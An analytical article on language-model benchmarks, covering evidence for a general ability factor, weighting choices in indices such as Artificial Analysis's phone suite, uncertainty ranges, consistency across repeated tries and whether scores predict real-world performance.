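These four percentages measure different things. Krakauer used only five benchmarks, which raises the share, while Epoch AI included a much wider range of tasks. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the results look more one-dimensional than they are. Still, a share of about half across such varied tests is far more than unrelated benchmarks would produce.

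An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) did not find one dominant factor. Kearns reports that they needed three factors to explain the scores of 29 models, and that the largest accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. But the three factors fitted the data poorly, and 29 models are few for such an analysis.

Haznitrama and colleagues also looked for abilities outside the general factor by adapting three psychological tests. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with ordinary benchmark results, but the image version of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker completes a pattern, correlated at only 0.09. They tested only ten models, so the true correlation for the image version could be well above or below zero.

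### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer divided models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming benchmark HumanEval:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
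| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that developers all followed the same recipe in the second period, then began to specialise in reasoning, programming and tool use. The first component's fall from 92% to 64% fits that explanation, but the last period has only four models. When Krakauer scrambled the scores of the seven models in the third period, the first component still reached 64% about one time in twenty, and chance would produce such a result more often with four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the last period is too small to test and that no second factor could be confirmed in any period.

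Comparing the two middle periods gives better evidence. With GPQA Diamond included as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92% to 77%. Each period had seven models, which is still very few, but both shares were well above those from the scrambled data.

Release dates also inflate the first component's overall share of 90%. Newer models are better than older ones at most things, so any two benchmarks will correlate across several years of releases. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share fell to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive.

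Krakauer's claim about trade-offs is weaker. After removing the first component, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which Krakauer takes as a sign that improving in one area makes models worse in another. But removing the component produces negative correlations by itself. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, the remainders for each model add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on another. With five benchmarks, the average correlation would be about −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs.

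### What 4,000 leaderboard entries show

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six structures that might explain the scores, using answers to items from six benchmarks for more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The misfit column shows how far the correlations implied by each structure differ from the real ones, so lower is better. The last column shows the probability that the structure ranks a withheld right answer above a withheld wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing.

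| Structure | Misfit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability only | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six related benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus six unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general ability plus six related benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

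The researchers prefer a bifactor structure, which has a general ability plus six unrelated ones. It does well on both measures, but its lead is small. Four of the other five structures have a misfit within 0.01 of its own, and the structure with unrelated abilities predicts the withheld answers just as well. That structure has clearly the worst misfit, which is good evidence against treating the benchmarks as unrelated, but the figures are much weaker evidence for any particular arrangement of the general and specific abilities.

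The benchmark labels are also only a rough guide to the specific parts. Flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers randomly assigned items to benchmarks, and every structure underestimated the links between items from different benchmarks.

Hardy and colleagues then asked where the variation in scores comes from. About 43% came from differences in benchmark difficulty and about 9% from who contributed the model. The model's basic design accounted for 4% and its type of deployment and tuning for 2%. Differences in difficulty don't affect rankings when all models take the same benchmarks. If those differences are excluded, contributors account for about 15% of the remaining variation (0.086 ÷ 0.569). The contributor label combines many things, including training data, tuning and documentation, so this figure does not show that any one of them raises scores.

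Model size predicted the general factor much more reliably than it predicted raw scores. The researchers measured this as:

reliability = β² ÷ (β² + τ²)

Here β is the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, and τ is the standard deviation of that gain across settings. The reliability was 0.53 for raw scores, so τ was almost as large as β. For the general factor it was 0.97, so τ was only about 18% of β.

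Raw scores mix benchmarks on which results improve with model size at different rates, and this caused about 30% of the instability. The general factor avoids that problem because it is a single quantity. Hardy and colleagues warn that the two reliabilities are not directly comparable, since they measure slightly different kinds of variation. The 0.97 figure means that the average gain from size is stable, not that size determines 97% of general ability. Individual models can still be far above or below that average.

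With the general factor removed, size still clearly improved the part specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, but had little effect on the other five specific parts. This fits the evidence that models need parameters to store facts. Instruction tuning raised the part specific to IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and seemed to lower the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, but a single overall score would not show either change.

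Ranking models by the general factor also changed the top of the leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. A single number can therefore be useful for separating good models from bad ones but a poor way to pick the best.

### Predicting a test from other tests

If benchmarks measure a shared ability, results on some of them should predict results on another. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, leaving out one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns used the weakest 80% of results on the missing task to learn how scores on it depend on those abilities, then predicted the strongest 20%. This is a demanding test because the scores to be predicted are higher than any in the learning data.

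Kearns compared three ways of making the prediction. The average squared errors, on a scale adjusted for guessing, were:

| Basis for the prediction | Average error | Without the Temporal Sequences task |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors that depend partly on model size | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Five principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

Other scores were much better predictors than size. Kearns argues that the factors also generalise better than the components because they allow for errors specific to each task. But that difference was not statistically significant, and most of it came from one task, Temporal Sequences, which involves working out when something could have happened.

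Both successful methods used five dimensions, so the result shows that scores on some tests can predict scores on others, but not that one ability is enough to do so. The tasks also came from the same benchmark and shared a multiple-choice format. Predicting how well a model writes or uses software would be harder.

Kearns also suspects that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflects model size. In a standard factor analysis of these tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and size accounted for about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns added size to the analysis and adjusted the scores for guessing and for the S-shaped effect of ability, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

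Kearns concludes from this that the dominant factor was an illusion. However, the adjusted scores gave nearly the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) without any information about size, so the adjustment seems to have broken up the factor, rather than the inclusion of size. The new factors can also be related to each other, so a general ability could still underlie them. A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size, so size explains only part of the pattern.

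### Why the factor may be weak within one size class

All the shares above come from groups that mix models of very different strength. Someone choosing a model to run on a phone compares models with roughly 1 to 5 billion parameters, and usually only the best of those. Correlations between test scores tend to be weaker in such a narrow group, even when the tests are the same. For example, height and weight are much less correlated among pupils of nearly the same height than across a whole school.

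The standard formula for this effect, known as range restriction, uses the score on one benchmark as the measure of ability. If *r* is the correlation in the full group and *k* is the share of the original spread that remains, the correlation in the narrow group is:

new correlation = *r* × *k* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *k*²)

Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks. If the spread of ability falls to 30% of the original, this becomes:

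0.82 × 0.3 ÷ √(1 − 0.672 + 0.672 × 0.09) = 0.39

If five benchmarks were all related to this degree, the first component's share would fall from 86% to about 51%. The formula assumes that the relationship is linear and that scores scatter around the line equally at every level. If the narrower group varies less in a hidden ability that affects both benchmarks, the correlation falls further, to about 0.29.

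Whether 30% is realistic depends on which models are being compared. In Kearns's data, models of the same size would still have about 73% of the full spread on the dominant factor (√(1 − 0.47)), because the leaderboard contains many poor models of every size. With that much spread, a correlation of 0.82 would fall only to 0.72. A shortlist of five good models for a phone would have much less spread, so a lead on one test would be a weaker guide to results on another. For example, VibeThinker-3B and Qwen3.5-4B ranked in opposite orders in mathematics and science.

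Range restriction may also explain some of the decline that Krakauer reports. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, and models near the top of a benchmark have less room to differ. This could have lowered the correlations even if developers had not specialised.

### A summary of scores is not a cause

A general factor summarises how scores vary together, but it doesn't show that anything inside the models corresponds to it. Similarly, larger supermarkets stock more kinds of bread, cheese and wine, so a shop's size would predict all three numbers, but adding a shelf of bread would not add more cheese. Psychologists have had the same argument about human intelligence since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer notes that some theories explain this pattern without any single mental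 ability, for instance by proposing that the tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills.

Epoch AI describes two possibilities for language models, either of which would produce a strong general factor in their scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them.

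In their paper on faulty items, Hardy and colleagues give a reason to expect that something close to one general ability explains the scores. Language models all learn by predicting the next piece of internet text, and this shared training may matter more than anything developers do afterwards. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the opposite view, because Anthropic's focus on programming and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

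Correlations alone can't settle whether one general ability explains the scores, but changing one thing in a model and measuring the effect on several abilities can help. When Thinking Machines ran the middle layers of a model more times, the model became better at following links but no better at recalling facts. Training VibeThinker-1.5B on reasoning raised its AIME 2025 score by 70 points and its science score by 30. These results suggest that small models have at least partly separate abilities, and that improving one can bring some improvement in another. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on mathematics training to improve factual recall, however strong the general factor is.

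### Text-prediction loss as a rival measure

Another way to get a single number is to skip the questions and measure how well a model predicts text. This measure, called text-prediction loss, avoids the floor effect and needs no program to mark answers. According to Kearns, researchers found in 2020 that this loss falls smoothly as developers increase a model's size, training data and computing power together.

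Researchers often express the loss as perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(loss in bits per token)

A loss of 3 bits per token gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Models divide text into tokens differently, so a fair comparison needs a common unit such as bits per byte.

The average loss over a whole text can hide a large change in what a model can do. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text is the answer to a sum, and training raises the model's probability for it from 10% to 90%. The model goes from usually failing the sum to usually solving it, yet the average loss falls by only about 0.003 bits per token.

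The loss can also change while a model's answers stay the same. If the probability of the right token falls from 50% to 30% but it remains the most probable token, the loss on that token rises from 1 bit to 1.7 bits. A model that always picks the most probable token would still give the same answer.

Reinforcement learning makes loss harder to interpret because it rewards successful answers instead of accurate prediction of ordinary text, so it can make a model more capable without a matching fall in loss. Loss is useful for choosing between training texts when everything else stays the same. It is less useful for comparing finished small models, because two language models that run on phones may have equal loss but very different later training, which users will notice.

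## Combining scores into a headline number

Estimating a general factor requires results from many models, so publishers usually combine a suite's scores into an index with simpler arithmetic, most often an average. The choice of average can change which of the best few models that fit on a phone ranks first, but it matters little when comparing a strong model with a weak one, since the strong model is probably ahead on most benchmarks.

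### Four ways to average the same results

Suppose we test four models on three benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about common sense, mathematics problems, and tasks that require software tools. Guessing would score 50% on the yes-or-no questions and 0% on the other two.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 60 | 70 | 85 | 62 | C |
| Mathematics | 90 | 65 | 60 | 55 | A |
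| Tool use | 45 | 50 | 47 | 74 | D |
| Simple average | 65.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 63.7 | A |
| Average in which tool use counts for half | 60.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 66.3 | D |
| Chance-corrected average | 51.7 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 51.0 | C |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | B |

A simple average adds up the scores and divides by the number of benchmarks. Model A has the highest one because its lead in mathematics is so large. In a weighted average, each benchmark has a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

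index = sum of (weight × score)

A developer who mainly needs tool use might give that benchmark a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Model D then scores 0.25 × 62 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.5 × 74 = 66.3, well ahead of the other models.

A chance-corrected average rescales scores so that random guessing earns zero, then combines them. On a yes-or-no test, Model C's 85% becomes 70% and Model A's 60% becomes 20%, which doubles Model C's lead from 25 points to 50 and is enough to put it first overall. Without the correction, benchmarks with few answer options have less influence than their nominal weights, because guessing pushes every score into the upper part of the scale.

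An average rank does not reflect how far apart the models' scores are. Model B comes second on every benchmark and has the best average rank, 2.0, although its simple average score is the lowest of the four models.

A model's average rank also depends on which other models are included. Suppose Model X beats Model Y on two of three benchmarks, so X has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Then two more models are added. They finish below both X and Y on those two benchmarks, but between Y and X on the third. X's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2.0, while Y's average is still 1.67. Y therefore moves ahead of X, although neither model's scores have changed.

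Methods based on ranks can also disagree with one another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), which uses voting rules from elections, gives an example with four systems and five tasks. One system comes first on two tasks and last on the other three. It wins if only first places count, but it comes last under the Borda count, which gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. It gets 6 points, and the winner gets 9.

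With ranks, a developer gains less from a huge score on a few benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on for it to top a leaderboard (a public ranking of models). The calculation assumed that training on a task makes the model the best at that task and leaves its other scores unchanged. On BIG-Bench Hard, with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model would need training on 13 tasks under a simple average, 12 under the median, and 22 under mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. On MMLU, with 57 subjects and 22 models, the figures were 16 under a simple average and 44.5 under mean win rate.

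Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice on one multiple-choice test can raise scores on others, so the true numbers are probably lower for every method. Publishers still face a trade-off, because mean win rate is harder to game, but a model's score can rise or fall just because other models have joined the list.

### How weights change the winner

Any choice of weights reflects a judgment about what matters to readers. A publisher that gives every benchmark the same weight is treating, for example, following instructions and knowing graduate-level science as equally important.

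Liquid AI's *Introducing Pipette* compares two models with 8 billion parameters, Granite-4.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B, which run at almost the same speed on a laptop and use almost the same memory. Granite leads by 7.3 points on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, and Ministral leads by 14.0 points on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. If the two scores are averaged with equal weights, Ministral comes out 3.4 points ahead. Granite comes out ahead only if instruction following counts more than 1.9 times as much as science. That weighting would suit an app that fills in forms, but not a science tutor.

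Universal Computing Research's *Compact Language Model Index* ranks 18 models with 1.4 million to 494 million parameters by a weighted average of chance-corrected scores. Three benchmarks of common sense make up half of the index, school science questions a quarter, and BLiMP, a test of grammar, the remaining quarter. LFM2 350M leads with 43.2, just ahead of Qwen2.5 0.5B with 43.0. If all six benchmarks had equal weights, LFM2 would lead by 39.2 to 37.3. If the index dropped the grammar test instead, LFM2 would lead by 38.2 to 34.4. Qwen2.5 comes so close only because grammar, where it leads by more than 10 points, has such a large weight. That weight is reasonable when some of the models have only a few million parameters and may struggle to form a sentence, but it is harder to justify for someone choosing between the top two.

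On some leaderboards, the weights depend on what users happen to ask. Visitors to LMArena, now called Arena, enter their own prompts, see replies from two models and vote for the better one, so the most common kinds of prompt have the most influence on the ranking. Jung, Lee and colleagues examined 135,634 of these votes on 53 models in *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026). About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. Users asked 205 times how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry".

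The overall ranking matched the rankings for some kinds of prompt much better than others. Its correlation with the ranking for home maintenance questions was over 0.93, but with the ranking for data processing and analysis it was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing, so the overall ranking would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for that work.

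### The phone suite and its tie for first place

The phone suite that Artificial Analysis launched in August 2026 includes any model that fits in 8 GB of memory after compression. The 8 GB includes the working memory the model needs for a context of about 8,000 tokens, which is the text it can take into account at once. Every test uses a build at 4 bits or fewer that a phone could load. At launch, the suite covered 41 builds, 33 of which ran on an iPhone 17 Pro.

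Its five benchmarks have equal weights, but one of them has two parts:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Share of the index |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL | Choose and use software tools, or decline if none fits | 20% |
| IFBench | Follow precise instructions, such as a word limit | 20% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 20% |
| MATH-500 | Solve competition problems | 20% |
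| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Recall facts | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Avoid a wrong answer when it does not have the right one | 10% |

The non-hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model avoided a wrong answer:

non-hallucination rate = 1 − (wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly)

Suppose a model answers 10 out of 100 questions correctly, gives 30 wrong answers and declines to answer the other 60. It gave wrong answers to 30 of the 90 questions it didn't get right, so its rate is 1 − 30 ÷ 90, or 67%. Partly correct answers also count as avoiding a wrong one. Artificial Analysis includes the rate because a small model can't be expected to answer many questions about obscure facts correctly, but users need it to decline those it can't answer.

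Nanbeige4.2-3B and LFM2.5-2.6B tied for first place with 63, ahead of Ornith-1.0-9B with 62 and the reasoning version of Qwen3.5 9B with 61. The two leaders have quite different strengths. Nanbeige scored 76% on tool use, within a point of the best model, and its scores in mathematics and science were also among the highest. LFM2.5-2.6B scored 59% on following instructions, the highest of any model that ran on the iPhone.

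The largest known difference between them is in how they handle questions they can't answer. LFM2.5-2.6B had a non-hallucination rate of 79% and Nanbeige had 33%. At a tenth of the total weight, that gap is worth:

(79 − 33) × 0.10 = 4.6 points

LFM2.5-2.6B tied only because of its AA-Omniscience points. On the other four benchmarks alone, it would have ranked below Nanbeige, Ornith and Qwen3.5 9B.

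Accuracy and non-hallucination have the same weight in the index, but non-hallucination has more influence on the order because the models' scores on it differ more. Ornith had the highest accuracy of the leading models, at only 15%, so a lead in accuracy could be worth at most about 1.5 points. Non-hallucination rates among the leaders ranged from 1% to 79%, a difference worth 7.8 points. A model that declined every factual question would have an accuracy of 0% and a non-hallucination rate of 100%, which would add 10 points to its index even though it would be useless as an offline reference book.

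Whether the tie is fair therefore depends on how the model will be used. Confident wrong answers matter to someone who will ask it about medicines on a hiking trip, but a person who wants it to rewrite text already on the phone can largely ignore them and might prefer Nanbeige.

Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5-2.6B, also developed and ran the speed and memory tests. In those tests, the model finished a standard reply in 8.0 seconds, against 21.4 for Nanbeige, and used little more than half as much memory. Artificial Analysis checked the method, and Liquid AI has published the test software so others can repeat the measurements. Artificial Analysis ran the ability tests itself, so the tie at 63 does not depend on Liquid AI's measurements.

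### How the answer limit changes the order

The scores of 63 come from tests with a context limit of 16,000 tokens (16K), which has to hold both the question and the reply. Replies that the limit cuts off count as wrong. Artificial Analysis also published results with a limit of 64,000 tokens and with a time limit of one minute per answer on an iPhone 17 Pro:

| Model | 16K tokens | 64K tokens | One minute |
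|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 63 | 65 | 18 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 63 | 64 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | 61 | 64 | 14 |
| Ling 3.0 Tiny | 59 | 66 | not listed |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 58 | not listed | 47 |

When the limit is 64K tokens, Ling 3.0 Tiny moves into first place. When the limit is one minute, LFM2.5-8B-A1B leads, followed by LFM2-2.6B-Exp with 45 points and the non-reasoning version of Gemma 4 E4B with 44. Under that limit, the models that tied at 63 are 20 points apart.

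Most of the change comes from how much the models write. Qwen3.5 9B reached the 16K limit in 29% of its replies, so a higher limit helps it. It produced 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the suite, while the reasoning version of Gemma 4 E4B produced 5.2 million and scored within two points of it. Nanbeige writes about 14 tokens per second on the iPhone, or about 850 in a minute, and most of its reasoning needs more than that.

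None of the three limits is clearly the right one. The 64K results are closest to what the models can do with plenty of time, but a context that large doesn't fit in a phone's memory, and a reply of that length could take 20 minutes. Even 16K is generous, since phone software often allows fewer than 4,000 tokens. One minute is probably closer to how long people will wait, but those results depend on the speed tests, because each model's limit is its measured speed multiplied by 60 seconds. The top two models on the one-minute list both come from Liquid AI. The company designs models to run fast on phones, so their ranking is no sign of bias, but it is a good reason for someone else to repeat the measurements.

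### The weights of Intelligence Index v5

Artificial Analysis made very different choices for its main index, which covers models of all sizes. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 5 in October 2026. It has four categories, each worth a quarter of the total, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists which tests have private questions or answers:

| Category | Private or held-out material | Public material |
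|---|---|---|
| Office work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5% | GDP.pdf 5% |
| Programming | FrontierCode 2.0 15% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard questions 10% | Terminal-Bench-Science 15% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15% | HLE-Diamond 10% |

The private or held-out share adds up to 60%. AA-Omniscience is the only benchmark that appears in some form in both the main index and the phone suite, but its parts are weighted differently in each. In the phone suite, accuracy and non-hallucination count equally. In version 5 of the main index, accuracy counts for 10% of the total and non-hallucination for 5%. A phone score of 63 and a main index score of 20 are therefore not on the same scale, although they come from the same company.

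The weights of individual questions differ even more than those of whole tests. CritPt has 40 physics questions for 10% of the index, so each is worth 0.25 points. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and one more right answer adds about 0.003 points through accuracy, so a physics question counts about 75 times as much.

When the index changed from version 4.3 to version 5, the lead of the best model over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, although Kimi's developer had not yet released its weights. Open-weight models may have had inflated scores on the old public tests, but the total can't show how much of the growth came from the use of private tests, because Artificial Analysis also added two benchmarks, removed three, revised three others and changed the benchmarks' weights in the index.

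The results on individual tests suggest that privacy is at most part of the explanation. Kimi trailed by the most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, and both are public. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, where Claude had 68%, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, where Claude had 59%. Weighted as in the index, these two gaps come to:

(68 − 37) × 0.10 + (59 − 34) × 0.15 = 6.9 points

That is more than half of the 12-point difference. Kimi had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. The new index may be harder for open-weight models mainly because it includes more difficult scientific work.

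### Two models with the same index score

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Inkling 2 Mini a score of 20 on the main index, the same as Qwen3.8 27B. Both models are too large for a phone. Their secondary scores separate them clearly:

| Average per task | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens written | about 152,000 | about 110,000 |
| Cost | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |

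Inkling generates more tokens but finishes in about a quarter of the time, because it uses far fewer parameters for each token. Token counts alone would mislead a reader about speed and cost.

The costs are what companies charge to run the models in data centres. They matter to an app developer who pays for every request, but someone who runs the model on a laptop pays for electricity instead and has to wait for the output. Neither model is an obvious choice for people who don't mind using the cloud, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28 at $0.15 per task. The two models' shared score of 20 also doesn't show whether they are good at the same things.

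A single model can have several index scores, depending on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04 per task. A headline score is therefore incomplete without the setting and cost.

### Uncertainty ranges and shared ranks

An average has a sampling error like any other score. If the errors of the components are independent, they combine like this:

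error of the index = √(sum of (weight × error of the component)²)

The top four models on the phone suite scored between 61 and 63. At scores like these, the 95% range for the index is about 1.9 points either way, or somewhat less because the suite repeats most questions. Most of the error comes from the science test because it has only 198 questions. The averages alone do not separate the four models, but an item-by-item comparison might separate some of them.

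An index can give models a shared rank when their scores are too close to separate. *Compact Language Model Index* lists LFM2 350M and Qwen2.5 0.5B both as "1–2" because their scores differ by only 0.2 points. It also prints a 95% range beside each score, such as 42.0 to 44.2 for LFM2.

The index can separate two models even when their ranges overlap, because it compares them item by item, which is more precise than comparing their totals. For example, SLM 10M scored 20.3, with a range of 19.1 to 21.2, and GPT-S2 5M scored 19.3, with a range of 18.2 to 20.3. The index separates them, giving SLM 10M a rank of 11–13 and GPT-S2 5M a rank of 13–14. Pythia 160M scored 20.2 and can't be told apart from either, so its rank is 11–14.

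Ordinary rank ranges assume that people check the ranking only once, after all the results are in. But people check a live leaderboard repeatedly, and each check is another chance to see a false difference. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in. Methods meant to produce a false statement in at most 5% of cases produced at least one in 30% to 51% of the runs. A new model in first place may therefore deserve less attention than its published range suggests, unless the range accounts for repeated checks.

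A different kind of range helps readers who care about a task that is not in the suite. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) works out which ranks are plausible for a model on each benchmark, then combines them to predict a range for its rank on a new benchmark of the same kind. Two models can have the same poor average rank, one because it is mediocre at everything and the other because it is excellent at some tasks and terrible at others. The range is narrow for the mediocre model and wide for the uneven one, which could still be the best choice for a particular job.

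### Consistency across repeated tries

Readers can't tell from an average over several tries whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose Model A always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right, while Model B has a 90% chance on every question. Both average 90%. If each question is asked four times, Model A is right every time on 90% of them, but Model B on only about 66% (0.9⁴). Model A is easier to build an app around, because the developer can find out what it can't do.

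In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models from leading companies, including some of the faster and cheaper ones.

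The best five models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 85.8%. The weaker models fell much further. The gap between solving a family of variants at least once in four tries and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across models. Models that score almost the same when one success is enough can therefore differ greatly in reliability.

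The figures don't measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about pictures. They also didn't test phone-sized models, but the measure would be easy to apply to them. The phone suite already runs each question five times in every benchmark except AA-Omniscience, so calculating the share of questions that a model gets right all five times would need no new tests.

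### What should appear beside a headline score

The best argument for a headline score is that people can't study dozens of models in detail and need a way to cut the list down. Artificial Analysis calls its index a more useful summary than any other existing measure, but offers no evidence that people who use it choose better models. To work as a first filter, though, a score only has to keep most of the suitable models on the shortlist, and an average can often do that even when its exact ranking is unreliable.

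No controlled experiment seems to have tested how readers interpret leaderboards, for instance by showing two groups the same results with different headline figures. The closest evidence is from *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), which interviewed eight computer science researchers and concluded that all of them distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide. The paper's own counts do not fully match that conclusion. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and only three described using them to narrow down a list. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. When asked what was missing from leaderboards, seven wanted to see costs and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. One said that the difference between 68% and 72% on MMLU meant nothing to them.

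Jung and colleagues let ten people with experience of AI models choose and weight the kinds of prompt in the LMArena data. One was evaluating models for mathematics lessons and left out topics above the students' level. Another ignored a model's 100% win rate because it came from very few votes. A third had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the kinds of prompt they had chosen. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that participants picked better models than they would have from the ordinary ranking. People can also pick weights that favour a model they already like.

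Until someone runs such experiments, the case for particular secondary scores has to rest on the mistakes that a headline figure alone allows. These would prevent most of them:

- the score on every component, with its weight, so that readers can work out an average for their own needs
- an uncertainty range, and a shared rank for models that the test can't separate
- how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and how often it was right on every try
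- the token or time limit, the share of replies that reached it, and the score under at least one stricter limit
- the time, memory and cost for the same build and settings that produced the score
- the version of the index, and any test partner that makes one of the models

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, the live page for the phone suite, already has much of this. It opens with a chart of average score against reply time, so the headline has two parts. Lower down, it gives the share of replies that ran out of space and the scores on all six components. The published methodology describes no uncertainty ranges or shared ranks. Those would matter most at the top of the list, where readers are likely to treat a one-point lead as a reason to choose one model over another.

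## Whether benchmark scores predict performance in use

Someone who picks a model because it leads an index by a point assumes that it will also do better at work outside the index. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts results on such work. It is separate from construct validity, because a benchmark could measure school arithmetic very well and still not help forecast how well a model rewrites emails. Kearns tested predictive validity by forecasting scores on one reasoning task from scores on 18 others, but the test was lenient because all the tasks came from the same benchmark.

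### How to test a forecast

In a sound study, the researchers choose the models, including the exact build of each, and collect their public scores before measuring anything else, so that they can't later drop a model that doesn't fit the pattern. They then give every model the same task, separate from the benchmarks, such as answering 200 requests from an app's users. The replies are marked by people who don't know which model wrote them. Finally, the researchers compare the models' ranking on the task with their ranking by public score.

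The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of (difference in rank)² ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

A made-up example with four large and four small models shows how this figure can mislead:

| Model | Rank by public score | Rank on the app's task |
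|---|---|---|
| Large A | 1 | 4 |
| Large B | 2 | 3 |
| Large C | 3 | 2 |
| Large D | 4 | 1 |
| Small E | 5 | 8 |
| Small F | 6 | 7 |
| Small G | 7 | 6 |
| Small H | 8 | 5 |

The squared differences add up to 40, so the correlation is 1 − 240 ÷ 504 = 0.52. The public score seems to be a moderately useful forecast only because the large models beat the small ones. Within each size class the order is exactly reversed, so a developer who needs a small model and picks the one with the best public score gets the worst of the four.

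Researchers should report the correlation between public benchmark scores and performance in use within each size class as well as across all sizes. They should also check whether those scores predict performance any better than parameter count, which anyone can look up. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests how reliably models can operate particle physics software, parameter count had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the score across 34 deployments. But two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 0.815 and 0.336.

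### Common-sense benchmarks and eight other tasks

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used this design to compare small models' public scores with their results in deployment or with users' judgments. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) came closest. It tested 23 downloadable models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. It then tested the same models on eight tasks that call for similar everyday reasoning, such as recognising that someone in a story has a false belief or understanding an indirect request.

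A few of the predictions were good. WinoGrande scores, for example, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. Several other tasks had no reliable positive correlation with the benchmarks, and some correlations with a test of implied meaning were negative. On average, a model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places. Shuffling the ranks of 23 models at random would give an average difference of 7.7 places, so across all the tasks the benchmarks did only a little better than chance. On average, the top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task had at most about one model in common.

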